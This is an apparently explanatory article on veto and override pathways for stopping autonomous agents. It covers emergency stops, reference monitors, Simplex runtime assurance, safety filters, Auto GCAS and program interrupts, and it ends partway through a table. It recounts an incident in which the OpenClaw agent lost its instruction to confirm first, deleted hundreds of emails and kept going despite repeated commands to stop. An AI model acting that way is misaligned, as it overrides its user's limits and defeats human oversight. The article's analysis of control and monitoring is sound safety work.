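# Veto and override mechanisms in the control of autonomous agents

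## What is a veto pathway, and what is it kept separate from?

A veto pathway stops an autonomous agent without going through the part of the agent that decides what to do. For example, pressing the red emergency-stop button on a factory robot halts its motors whether the robot is following its program, being steered by joystick or running a self-test. Engineers build similar pathways into aircraft, and programmers now add them to software agents in which a language model, a program trained to predict and produce text, chooses the actions.

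Autonomous software agents write code, run commands and handle mail for hours between human checks, so nobody is there to refuse a bad step as it happens. A person who returns to find the work going wrong needs a way to stop the agent that works even if the agent has misread or lost the instruction to stop.

### The terms

An agent is a system, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them to complete a task. Its controller is the part that chooses the next action, such as turning left at the sofa. In the vacuum cleaner, the controller is a program. Most agents can run in more than one operating regime, or mode, each with its own controller or rules. The vacuum cleaner may cover the whole room by itself, scrub one spot, or go where its owner steers it from a phone.

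A monitor watches the agent's state or proposed actions and decides whether to step in. For the vacuum cleaner at the top of the stairs, the monitor is a downward-facing sensor and a small circuit. A person can also be the monitor.

An intervention can be a veto or an override. A veto blocks an action without replacing it, as when a bank declines a card payment. An override replaces the controller's action with another, as when a driving instructor steers the learner's car away from the kerb. An override requires much more of whoever performs it, since the instructor has to know how to drive, while the bank doesn't need to know what the shopper should buy instead. The Simplex architecture, in which a simple trusted controller takes over a robot or aircraft from a complex one, uses overrides in this sense.

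The distinction between stopping and acting is less clear for moving machinery, because a motor without power may coast and a crane without power may drop its load. Stopping safely can then require an action, such as applying a brake. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to trigger "certain safeguard movements" where necessary.

An interrupt is a signal that suspends or ends an activity before it has finished, such as the signal sent by a washing machine's pause button. Shutdown is an interrupt that ends the agent's entire operation, as when someone holds down a laptop's power button to turn it off. A safe state is a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. A lift standing at a floor with its doors open is in a safe state, but one stuck between floors is harmless only for some minutes.

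A fail-closed design blocks the action if the check itself stops working. An office turnstile that stays locked when its card reader loses power is fail-closed. Many fire doors do the opposite and unlock in a power cut, because trapping people inside would be worse than letting a thief in.

### One component governs, and the stop works on all of them

At any given moment one component governs the agent's behaviour. The power to stop does not belong to that component, and a change of mode does not move it or switch it off. European law puts the idea almost in those terms. Under the Machinery Regulation, the mode an operator has selected takes priority over every other mode, "with the exception of the emergency stop", and the emergency stop must work "at all times, regardless of the operating mode". The regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to the automation company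 ABB, but the rule is older than the text. The International Organization for Standardization had it in its emergency-stop standard three decades ago: in the wording of ISO (1996), the stop function overrides all others "in all operating modes of the machine". (Machine-safety documents use "override" there to mean "take priority over", which is looser than the definition above.)

A veto pathway has to be separate from the controller and from the switch that chooses between controllers. If selecting a mode could disconnect the stop, the stop would work only in some modes. For the same reason, a veto should be separate from a coding agent's permission modes, which set how much the agent may do before it asks. The pathway also should not depend on the agent's corrigibility, its disposition to tolerate or assist correction and shutdown. Corrigibility is worth having, but people build a separate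 pathway so that they can stop an agent that lacks it.

Whether someone "can stop" an agent involves three separate questions: who may invoke the stop, where it takes effect, and what happens afterwards. A design can handle one of these well and another poorly.

Where a machine has several control positions, the Machinery Regulation requires that using one of them locks out the others, except for their stop controls. Only one person can operate the machine at a time, but anyone at a control position can stop it, and a stop command overrides a start command. This makes sense as long as a needless stop wastes only a few minutes, while a needless start can seriously injure someone.

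In a February 2026 incident, whether a stop command worked depended on where it took effect. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had connected her mailbox to OpenClaw, a software agent running on a Mac mini, and had told it to confirm before acting. By her account in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost that instruction during context compaction, when the software condenses a conversation that has grown too long for the model. It started deleting mail and continued despite her repeated commands to stop. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post reproduced in PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini*, and she had to end the program on the Mac mini itself.

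Yue had full authority, but her messages went to the controller as more text that the model might or might not act on, while ending the program on the Mac mini stopped the software that was carrying out the deletions. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a check's location determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block. Among the systems it covers, Progent tests conditions on an agent's tool calls (requests to run an outside function, such as sending an email), whereas ceLLMate intercepts the requests a browser sends to web servers. A check in the browser can block a purchase on a website but can't stop the agent from deleting a file from the disk.

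Mechanisms also differ in what happens after they intervene. An emergency stop on a machine latches, meaning that it holds until someone deliberately releases it, and the release permits a restart but does not cause one. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of a later edition of the ISO standard, lists the same requirement. Checks on software agents are often much milder. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that suspends each tool call, works out what state the call would lead to, and then either lets it run or blocks it. A block vetoes that one action without interrupting the agent's work, because the monitor discards the projected state and returns an explanation to the agent, which can immediately try something else.

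Stopping also does not undo anything. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for writing rules about tool calls and a program that enforces them. If a call passes the check and then fails halfway, it still uses up part of the agent's quota, and the system rolls nothing back.

### A warehouse robot

A robot that carries shelves around a warehouse might have four modes: automatic driving, manual driving by joystick, docking at the charger, and maintenance. It should stop if a person steps into its path, the load tips past a set angle, or someone presses the emergency button.

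Suppose first that the programmers of each mode handle each condition themselves. That makes 4 × 3 = 12 links between a condition and a halt, and all twelve must be right. If someone forgets to read the tilt sensor in the docking code, the robot is dangerous only when it tilts while docking, which may not happen for months.

A shared stop can instead act directly on the motors, through a contactor (a heavy-duty electrical switch) in their power line. Any of the three conditions opens the contactor without involving the code for the modes. Only three links then have to be correct, one from each condition to the contactor. With *m* modes and *c* conditions, the number of links falls from *m* × *c* to *c*.

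| | Each mode handles each condition | One shared stop at the motors |
|---|---|---|
| Links that must be right | 12 | 3 |
| The same, after adding a fifth mode | 15 | 3 |
| Cost of one wrong link | One condition, in one mode | One condition, in every mode |
| Part whose failure disables every stop | None among the links | The contactor |

Counting links makes the shared stop look somewhat safer than it is. If each link independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one fault is about 11 per cent for the first design, with twelve links, and 3 per cent for the shared design, with three. But a person who steps in front of the robot depends on just one link. In the first design, the chance that this link fails her is 1 per cent. In the shared design, the chance of failure is the same 1 per cent plus the chance that the contactor sticks, so she is slightly worse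 off if both are built with equal care.

A separate stop is the better choice because it has fewer parts to test, so each can be tested more carefully. A team with 120 hours for testing can give ten hours to each of twelve links, or thirty hours each to three links and the contactor. The separate stop also doesn't depend on the modes, so a fifth mode written in a hurry by somebody else two years later cannot break it.

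The contactor remains a single point of failure. If its contacts weld together, all three conditions fail in all four modes at once. A common remedy is to wire two contactors in series so that either can cut the power. If each sticks 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both stick one time in ten thousand. However, the failures may not be independent, since one power surge can weld both. Adding the second contactor also causes about twice as many needless halts, because either can open by mistake. The Machinery Regulation requires protective devices to be fail-closed, so that a missing or broken component stops the moving parts or prevents them from starting. It also treats the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards and not a substitute for them, so in the warehouse the driving software should still brake for people by itself.

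Maintenance requires an exception to one of the three stop conditions. A technician has to stand beside the robot while its wheels turn, and the person sensor would halt every test. The regulation allows a mode with a protective device disabled, provided that the mode selector simultaneously disables all other modes, lets dangerous functions run only while someone keeps hold of a control, lets them run only in conditions of reduced risk, and prevents anyone from starting them by tripping a sensor. If the selector cannot meet all four requirements, it must activate other protective measures. The emergency stop gets no such exemption. The shared stop's response to the person sensor therefore has to depend on the robot's mode, and that small piece of logic deserves as much testing as the contactor.

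### Anderson's reference monitor

The best-known statement of what such a mechanism needs comes from computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel advising the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried most about a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes a program to subvert the operating system from inside. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what that program's user may do. In this report's terms, it is a monitor with a veto over each access. Anderson set three requirements for it.

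The mechanism must always be invoked, which for a veto means that no action can bypass it. An emergency stop may sit idle for years and still meet this requirement, as long as all the current to the motors passes through its contactor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) applies the requirement even to the operating system. It adds that if the check has to be suspended for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. By this reasoning, maintenance software that can drive the warehouse robot's wheels directly would count as part of the stop.

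The mechanism must be tamper-proof. Anderson thought this requirement obvious, since a check that someone can alter guarantees nothing. A veto must be protected above all from the controller. For example, a robot that learns from experience should not be able to learn a wider tilt limit. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer's risk assessment fixes the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings where the change could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.

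The mechanism must also be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness someone can assure. Anderson had little faith in the alternative, which was to hire teams of attackers and see whether they got in. Such a team can reveal flaws, but if it finds none, no one knows whether the system is secure. At the time, no known team had failed to get in. The same requirement justifies the shared stop in the warehouse, where three links and a contactor are better than twelve links only because people can examine them more thoroughly.

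Anderson applied the requirements to the Honeywell 635 and its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself was counted as the monitor, the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The system was not tamper-proof either, since several teams had already broken into it.

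Anderson deliberately limited the concept by assuming that the system knows who each user is, that guards and locks protect the equipment, and that the hardware works or tolerates its own faults. It therefore doesn't cover a welded contactor. Anderson was concerned with hostile programs on working machines, while emergency-stop standards have mostly addressed broken parts. A veto over an autonomous agent has to withstand both hostile programs and broken parts. The Machinery Regulation moves in that direction by requiring control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts as well as faults.

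Researchers now apply the 1972 requirements to language-model agents. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare coding agents with operating systems and conclude that rules written into an agent's prompt, the text that instructs the model, satisfy none of the three. Yue's instruction to confirm before acting was such a rule. *Agenra* instead places a monitor between the agent and the tools. Its design requires that nobody can modify the monitor or the path from it to the tools, and a compact core with machine-checked proofs does the checking. The proofs cover how that core applies the policy its users have installed, and the monitor cannot enforce a requirement that those users left out.

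## How are robots and aircraft built with a separate safety controller?

Anderson's reference monitor only had to deny requests. When it denies a program access to a file, the program gets an error and nothing else happens. A robot or an aircraft keeps moving after a command is blocked, so its safety channel may also have to brake or steer. The channel also has to act early enough, because a moving machine can pass the point where any intervention would help before anything has visibly gone wrong.

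### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, set out an early design in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). Most robot builders at the time arranged their software as a chain from sensing through mapping and planning to the motors, and the robot could not run until every link existed. Brooks instead stacked complete control systems in layers. Layer 0 kept the robot from touching things, layer 1 made it wander, and layer 2 made it pick out distant places and head for them. He debugged layer 0 thoroughly and then never altered it. Each later layer only added modules and wires to what was already running. He called this a subsumption architecture because a higher layer can subsume, or take over, the role of a lower one.

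The modules are small programs that send each other messages along wires. A new layer interferes with an old one by attaching an extra wire. An inhibiting wire acts as a veto: it ends at a module's output, and a signal on it blocks that module's messages for a while. A suppressing wire acts as an override, because it ends at a module's input and a signal on it replaces the usual message with another. When Brooks's robot looks for an open corridor, for example, one module inhibits wandering so that the robot stays still while it takes pictures. When the robot is wandering, the new heading suppresses the simpler command to run away from obstacles.

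In Brooks's 1986 design, one message blocked a wire for a preset time. By *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he had shortened the block to two clock ticks, about 0.08 seconds on most of his robots, so the interfering module had to keep sending messages to maintain it. If that module crashes, the layer below can use the wire again almost at once. This lets a robot keep running when its higher layers fail, but it also means that a veto module fails open, because it stops blocking when it crashes.

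Brooks's first robot, Allen, had a ring of twelve sonar sensors. A module named Collide monitored the sonar readings and, when something was dead ahead, sent a halt message to the module that drove the robot forward. Collide had no information about what the robot was doing or why, and a halt message sent to a stationary robot was lost. When Brooks added wandering and exploring, this halting reflex "operated autonomously and unchanged", as a veto pathway should when a mode is added. The evidence that it worked is that Allen drove around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without a collision, though Brooks noted that the people there were careful to move slowly.

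No part of Allen was in charge of stopping. Brooks counted the lack of a central control module among the design's advantages, but it also makes the robot's safety harder to check. To find out what can stop Allen, an engineer has to read the wiring diagram, which shows, for instance, that the halt line runs to the module for driving forward but not to the module for turning in place. The architecture doesn't protect the halt line either. A later layer could suppress it like any other input, and the halt reflex kept working only because nobody added a wire that did so. Anyone can check for such a wire by eye in a robot with three layers, but they have to check again whenever a wire is added.

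Allen was also slow enough to wait until an obstacle was right in front of it before stopping. Brooks's group later built Tom and Jerry, two toy cars that moved fast relative to the range of their sensors, and had to add active braking. A heavier or faster machine has to start braking even sooner, and someone has to calculate how much sooner.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues gave that calculation a separate component in the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. The advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. It might be a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training and is hard to analyse. The baseline controller is simpler and may do the job badly, but engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe. The decision module is a monitor that chooses between the two controllers and can override the advanced one, so it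 has to be verified too.

Each control cycle runs as follows:

1. The sensors report the machine's state, such as its position and speed.
2. The advanced controller proposes a command.
3. The decision module works out whether the baseline controller could still keep the machine safe after one more step under the advanced controller.
4. If it could, the advanced controller's command goes to the motors. If not, the baseline controller takes over.
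5. Once there is enough room again, the decision module may hand control back.

Engineers then need to verify only the baseline controller and the decision module, in keeping with Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyse. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the proof does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat it when the main controller changes. "Run time assurance" is the general name for such designs.

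The third step depends on the distinction between admissible and recoverable states, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) defines. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit at that moment. The recoverable states are a smaller set within the admissible ones. If the machine starts in any recoverable state, the baseline controller keeps it in that set from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. Its state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but not recoverable because it cannot brake in time.

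The forward switching condition determines when the advanced controller hands over to the baseline controller. It must be true whenever the worst command the advanced controller could give would take the machine out of the recoverable set within one control step. The switch has to happen before the machine leaves that set, because afterward the baseline controller may not be able to keep it safe.

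Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall at 10 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², and the decision module checks it every 0.1 seconds. The baseline controller only brakes. The cart needs *v*²/(2 × 5) metres to stop from speed *v*, which is 10 metres at 10 m/s, so its state is recoverable if the wall is at least 10 metres away.

But the baseline controller has to take over before the wall is 10 metres away, because the cart moves between checks. In the worst case, the advanced controller accelerates fully for the next 0.1 seconds. The cart then covers 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 metres and reaches 10.2 m/s, and braking from that speed takes 10.2²/10 = 10.40 metres. The baseline controller therefore has to take over once the wall is closer than about 11.41 metres. If the wall is 11.42 metres away at one check, the advanced controller keeps control. At the next check the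 cart may be doing 10.2 m/s with 10.41 metres left, and the baseline controller will then stop it less than a centimetre from the wall.

The extra 1.41 metres are needed because the monitor checks only ten times a second. If it checked every 0.01 seconds, the cart could wait until 10.14 metres to hand over, and if it checked once a second, the cart would have to hand over at 25.4 metres. A machine with a slow monitor therefore has to hand over earlier, because ignoring the delay would make it dangerous.

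Handing control back needs a stricter rule, or the two controllers would swap places at every step. Mehmood and colleagues require the state to be safe for several steps ahead before the advanced controller resumes. Suppose the cart's baseline controller took over at 11.4 metres and the rule requires five safe steps. When the cart has slowed to 2 m/s, it has 1.8 metres left, but five steps, or half a second, of full acceleration followed by braking would take 2.15 metres. At 1 m/s it has 1.5 metres left and would need 1.15, so the advanced controller may resume.

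All of this assumes that the brakes work as specified. If the floor is wet and the cart can brake at only 4 m/s², the same decision module can let the cart hit the wall at up to about 4.6 m/s, even though its arithmetic is correct.

### Filters that change the command as little as possible

A Simplex switch takes all control away from the advanced controller, even if a slightly gentler command would have been safe. A safety filter corrects the command instead. In the notation of Hobbs and colleagues, the main controller asks for *u*<sub>des</sub>, and the filter sends the motors the command *u*<sub>act</sub> that solves

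minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖ subject to the machine remaining safe.

If the desired command is safe, the distance is zero and the command passes unchanged. Otherwise the machine gets the nearest safe one. This is still an override, though often a small one. (A shield, a relative of the filter, blocks or corrects actions that break rules written in logic.)

For the cart at 10 m/s, the simplest constraint is that it must still be able to stop after the next step. When the wall is 11 metres away, the filter changes a request for full acceleration to zero acceleration, because one more step at constant speed leaves exactly the 10 metres needed for braking. The cart must then brake at full force on the following step, so the filter delays the jolt by only a tenth of a second.

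Engineers avoid this with a control barrier function, *h*, which measures the remaining safety margin. For the cart, *h* = *d* − *v*²/10, where *d* is the distance to the wall. The usual constraint is d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large, but only more and more slowly as it runs out. One version for the cart would let each step use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin.

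The table shows the acceleration each method sends to the motors when the advanced controller outputs 2 m/s². Each row shows a separate instant when the cart is moving at 10 m/s.

| Distance to wall | Simplex switch | Filter: must still be able to stop | Filter: may use a tenth of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 20 m | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| 15 m | +2 | +2 | −2.5 |
| 12 m | +2 | +2 | −4.0 |
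| 11 m | −5 | 0 | −4.5 |
| 10 m | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The barrier function gives a smooth approach and changes each command as little as possible. But it starts changing commands at about 24 metres, so it can change a great many of them, while the switch doesn't override the advanced controller until 11.4 metres.

Researchers disagree about how well filters behave in practice. Hobbs and colleagues say that filters make smooth, minimally invasive corrections. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, object that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly, which shakes the machine and wears out its motors. They also object that the filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every control period. For some machines that problem is hard to solve in time, and when several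 constraints conflict it may have no solution. The cart's problem takes one line of algebra, so a filter suits it well. The switch has an advantage on a machine with complicated dynamics and a small computer, because the difficult mathematics can be done before the machine is turned on.

Some designs average the two controllers' commands, giving the baseline controller more weight as danger approaches. Jäger and colleagues warn that conflicting commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, the averaged command steers the robot straight into it.

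### Checking a plan instead of proving a controller

Simplex needs a baseline controller that has been proven safe, and for many machines nobody knows how to write one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) drop that requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (cyber-physical systems, or machines run by computers). Their design tolerates errors in both controllers because the decision module always holds a complete plan that it has already checked.

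The advanced controller proposes a single command. The baseline controller extends it into a plan that starts with that command and ends with something the machine can do indefinitely, such as standing still. The decision module then simulates the whole plan. If every state is admissible, including all those that follow from repeating the last command forever, the new plan replaces the stored one. If any state is inadmissible or the check takes too long, the decision module rejects the new plan and keeps the old one. The machine then carries out the next command of the stored plan.

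The safety proof assumes that the machine starts with a safe plan. After the machine carries out one step of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is also safe. The decision module replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan, so the machine has a safe plan at every step, whatever the two controllers produce. The proof holds only if the decision module is correct and the model of the machine is accurate, so those two parts still have to be verified.

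A decision module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this proof, but the machine would never do any work. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. The advanced controller keeps control at every step if its commands are always recoverable, if the baseline controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and if the decision module accepts every safe plan.

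The design was tested on simulated F-16 fighters, which start evenly spaced around a circle and fly towards the opposite side, so that without intervention they would all meet in the middle. The baseline controller came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original lookup table took up hundreds of gigabytes, and earlier researchers had compressed it into neural networks with some loss of accuracy. Most analysis of the system has covered encounters between two aircraft, so using it for many at once was risky. The first stored plan was for every aircraft to fly in clockwise circles forever.

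| Number of aircraft | Closest approach, neural networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex (limit 1,500 ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Unsafe | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks alone failed to keep them even 500 feet apart, the limit that defines a near mid-air collision. With four, the networks kept the aircraft safe but sent them on long detours, whereas Black-Box Simplex let them fly almost straight. With fifteen, the aircraft formed a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

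A margin of six inches at 550 miles per hour is acceptable only if the aircraft fly exactly as the decision module predicts, as the simulated aircraft did here. Computing time also limits the system. On the researchers' laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system chose a new command every two seconds. If one such laptop simulated all fifteen aircraft in turn, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each between commands. An aircraft with a safe stored plan would stay safe if a new command came late, but it would spend more time following old plans.

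### A delivery robot with two baseline controllers

Jäger and colleagues tested what happens when the model is not exact. Their wheeled parcel-delivery robot has to stay within a metre of its planned path along a pavement. How far it can stray and still recover depends on how sharply the path bends. A single recoverable set that holds for every bend has to be small, so the decision module takes over too often.

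A separate recoverable set was computed in advance for each narrow range of curvature, which took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. While the robot drives, the decision module estimates the curvature of the path ahead and uses only the sets for the bends the robot might meet. The robot has two baseline controllers. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from a wider range of positions, and the other drives at 1.5 m/s and generally gets back to the path sooner. A command from the advanced controller passes if either baseline controller could recover from the resulting state.

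The researchers then reversed the advanced controller's steering for three seconds at a time. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres. Looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough.

On the real robot, every configuration left the permitted strip with a one-step prediction, and in the worst case the robot ended up 11.4 metres from its path. The equations had left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Predicting half a second ahead reduced this to three violations in 129 interventions, and predicting 0.75 seconds ahead produced none in 70. All three violations happened with both baseline controllers installed, when the decision module switched directly to the faster one. With either controller alone, the robot stayed within the limit. Adding the second controller therefore made the real robot slightly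 less safe, although it had made the robot more capable in simulation.

The researchers chose 0.75 seconds by trial and error, and no proof covers the choice. The checks took only 0.028 milliseconds on average out of a 50-millisecond control period. In the 2025 version of the design, described in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues), the baseline controller stayed in charge for a fixed minimum time. The 2026 version returns control to the advanced controller as soon as the robot enters a small region around the path where the researchers have proved the baseline controller stable.

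### Auto GCAS

The best-known system of this kind in regular service is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over a fighter that is about to fly into the ground. In Simplex terms, the human pilot is the advanced controller. The baseline controller performs only one manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called out the altitude and then told him to pull up, and his instructor shouted "two recover" over the radio three times. Like Summer Yue's messages to OpenClaw, these warnings all went to the one part of the system that could not respond, in this case the unconscious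 pilot. Auto GCAS acted at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, a distance it would have fallen in about three seconds at the average speed of the dive.

These designs deliberately intervene late, letting the main controller's commands through until the machine nears the edge of the recoverable set. Fighter pilots often have good reason to fly low, and they would soon switch off a system that took control each time they did.

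The system needs no action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog. In a factory, by contrast, nobody's command outranks the emergency stop. A pilot override makes sense because the system mainly protects pilots who are unconscious, distracted or overloaded. An unconscious pilot will not use the override, and a conscious one may have information that the system lacks. The same feature would be a serious flaw if the main controller were a program, since a faulty program could override the system just when it was needed.

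The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to aircraft flying into the ground under a pilot's control, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these deaths. If both figures hold, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of F-16 deaths. The F-35 received it in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more aircraft types.

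Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. That is a strong result, but a system that fails once in 560 recoveries would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing it. Commercial aviation requires far greater reliability. Hobbs and colleagues cite a threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours for the most serious faults, and no affordable number of test flights could show that a system meets it. Engineers therefore want the safety channel to be simple enough to prove correct.

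### What the safety channel shares with the controller

A proof about the safety channel gives little assurance if the same fault can make the controller dangerous and disable the channel. Suppose a controller makes a dangerous mistake in one hour out of a thousand, and the safety channel misses one such mistake in a thousand. If the two fail independently, an accident happens about once in a million hours. Now suppose both rely on the same distance sensor, which fails in one hour out of ten thousand, and each sensor failure causes a dangerous mistake that the channel can't detect. Accidents become about a hundred times more frequent, and improving either program won't prevent the ones caused by the sensor.

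By this standard, the designs above are less separate than their diagrams suggest. Allen's halting reflex and its steering used the same sonar readings, and both ran on a computer outside the robot, so a halt depended on that computer and the link to it. On the delivery robot, both kinds of controller and the decision module use the same estimate of the robot's state, so an error in the estimated position affects all three. Auto GCAS is a software update for aircraft with compatible computers, and it moves the same control surfaces as the pilot does. However, it doesn't need the pilot to be conscious, and the accidents it prevents happen when the pilot loses consciousness.

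The safety controller and the main controller usually have to share some parts, since most machines have only one set of wheels or wings. Sensors, computers, power supplies and software are easier to duplicate. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unverified controllers on dedicated hardware so that they cannot crash an operating system that the decision module also needs.

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited in the 1980s, is the standard example of what can happen without a separate safety controller. In one mode, it treated patients directly with a weak electron beam. In the other, it fired a far stronger beam at a metal target, which converted the beam into X-rays before it reached the patient. The strong beam must never fire without the target in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, enforced this with independent circuits and mechanical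 interlocks. The designers of the Therac-25 left out much of that hardware and relied on software, so the computer that set up the beam also checked the set-up.

Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation found that in two of the accidents, both at a hospital in Texas, the operator had selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within a few seconds. The software missed part of the correction and fired the strong beam with no target in place. The Therac-20's software contained the same fault, but that machine had separate circuits that cut off the beam, so its users noticed only an occasional blown fuse.

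## What happens to a program when it is interrupted?

Stopping a program is messier than cutting off a beam, as the Therac-20's protective circuits did, because a program often does one job in several steps and can be stopped between two of them. Suppose a program moves 100 units from account A, which holds 500, to account B, which holds 200. It debits A and then credits B. If it stops between the two steps, A holds 400, B still holds 200, and 100 units are missing.

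### From break-ins to interrupts

The engineers who developed interrupts in the 1950s mostly wanted to pause programs, not end them. In *A Break-In System for Link*, Frederick Brooks (1956) proposed a way for one of the processors in IBM's Stretch project to switch programs whenever a signal arrived. The signal could come from outside the program, such as when a device finished reading data, or from a problem inside it, such as a number too large to store.

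Each reason for an interruption had its own bit in a 64-bit word. In a second word, the mask, the programmer marked which reasons could cause an interruption. The hardware compared the two words after every instruction, and if any bit was 1 in both, another program took over. No further interruption could happen until that program set the mask again. A program could therefore already postpone its own interruption by setting the mask.

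Brooks considered having programmers mark the places where a program could be interrupted without damage. He rejected this because it put the whole burden on whoever wrote the interrupted program, and because some signals had to be handled before the program reached the next marked place. Instead, the interrupting program had to save the other program's data, because the interrupting program almost always started from the same point, while the other could be at any point when it was interrupted.

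The alternative to an interrupt was polling, in which a program checks at intervals whether anything has happened. Edsger Dijkstra, in *My recollections of operating system design*, explains why it is hard to decide where to put the checks. If a program should check every 100 instructions, a check inside a ten-instruction loop runs ten times too often, but without one the program may loop for a long time and never check. With an interrupt, separate hardware watches for the signal, and the program can later resume "as if nothing had happened".

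With interrupts, two runs of the same program could differ, so a fault might never recur. Dijkstra panicked when his colleagues proposed an interrupt for the Dutch X1 computer in 1957, and he delayed the decision for three months. He then tried to convince himself that a program could always save and restore enough of the machine's state to resume correctly. Instead, he proved that this was not always possible on the X1 as designed, and his colleagues changed the hardware.

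Saving the machine's state is enough if the program will resume later. A shutdown ends the program permanently, so somebody has to decide what to do about the missing 100 units.

### Hoare's interrupt operator

Tony Hoare gave interruption a mathematical definition in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), his notation for programs that run side by side. CSP describes a process by its traces, which are the sequences of events it can go through. In the process *P* △ *Q*, *P* runs until the first event of *Q* occurs. From then on only *Q* runs, and *P* never resumes:

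traces(*P* △ *Q*) = { *s*⌢*t* | *s* ∈ traces(*P*) and *t* ∈ traces(*Q*) }

Here *s*⌢*t* means the sequence *s* followed by the sequence *t*.

Let *P* be the transfer, with the event *debit* followed by *credit*, and let *Q* be *stop* followed by *alarm*. The possible traces of *P* are the empty one, ⟨debit⟩ and ⟨debit, credit⟩. *Q* also has three, so *P* △ *Q* has nine. One of them is ⟨debit, stop, alarm⟩, in which the money is debited but never credited. The definition allows this trace, as it does the other eight.

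The operator models much of what a veto pathway should do. The process's environment determines when *Q* begins, and *Q*'s first event is available at every step of *P*. Hoare also required that this event be one *P* cannot take part in, so *P* cannot trigger the stop by itself.

But the definition doesn't specify what happens to unfinished work. *Q* receives no information about how far *P* got, and it cleans up only if someone writes it to do so. Hoare therefore defined a separate operator for checkpoints. One event marks the current state as satisfactory, and a later catastrophe restores the last marked state, or the initial state if there is none. With a checkpoint just before the debit, account A would get its 100 units back. In the notation, this restoration is a single event, but a real computer has to carry it out in steps, which can also be interrupted.

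### Strong abort, weak abort and suspension

Esterel, Gérard Berry's language for programs that must react to their surroundings, defines the moment of interruption more exactly. It treats time as a series of instants. In each one, the program reads its input signals and reacts to them as if the reaction took no time. Berry uses "preemption" for one activity's power to end or suspend another.

*The Esterel v5 Language Primer* describes three ways a signal can interrupt a program. A strong abort stops the program before it runs in the instant the signal arrives. A weak abort lets it run one last time in that instant to carry out its "last wills". Suspension freezes the program in each instant the signal is present and lets it continue afterwards.

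Suppose the transfer debits A in the first instant, credits B in the second and prints a receipt in the third. A stop signal is present only in the second instant.

| | Instant 1 | Instant 2 (signal present) | Instant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
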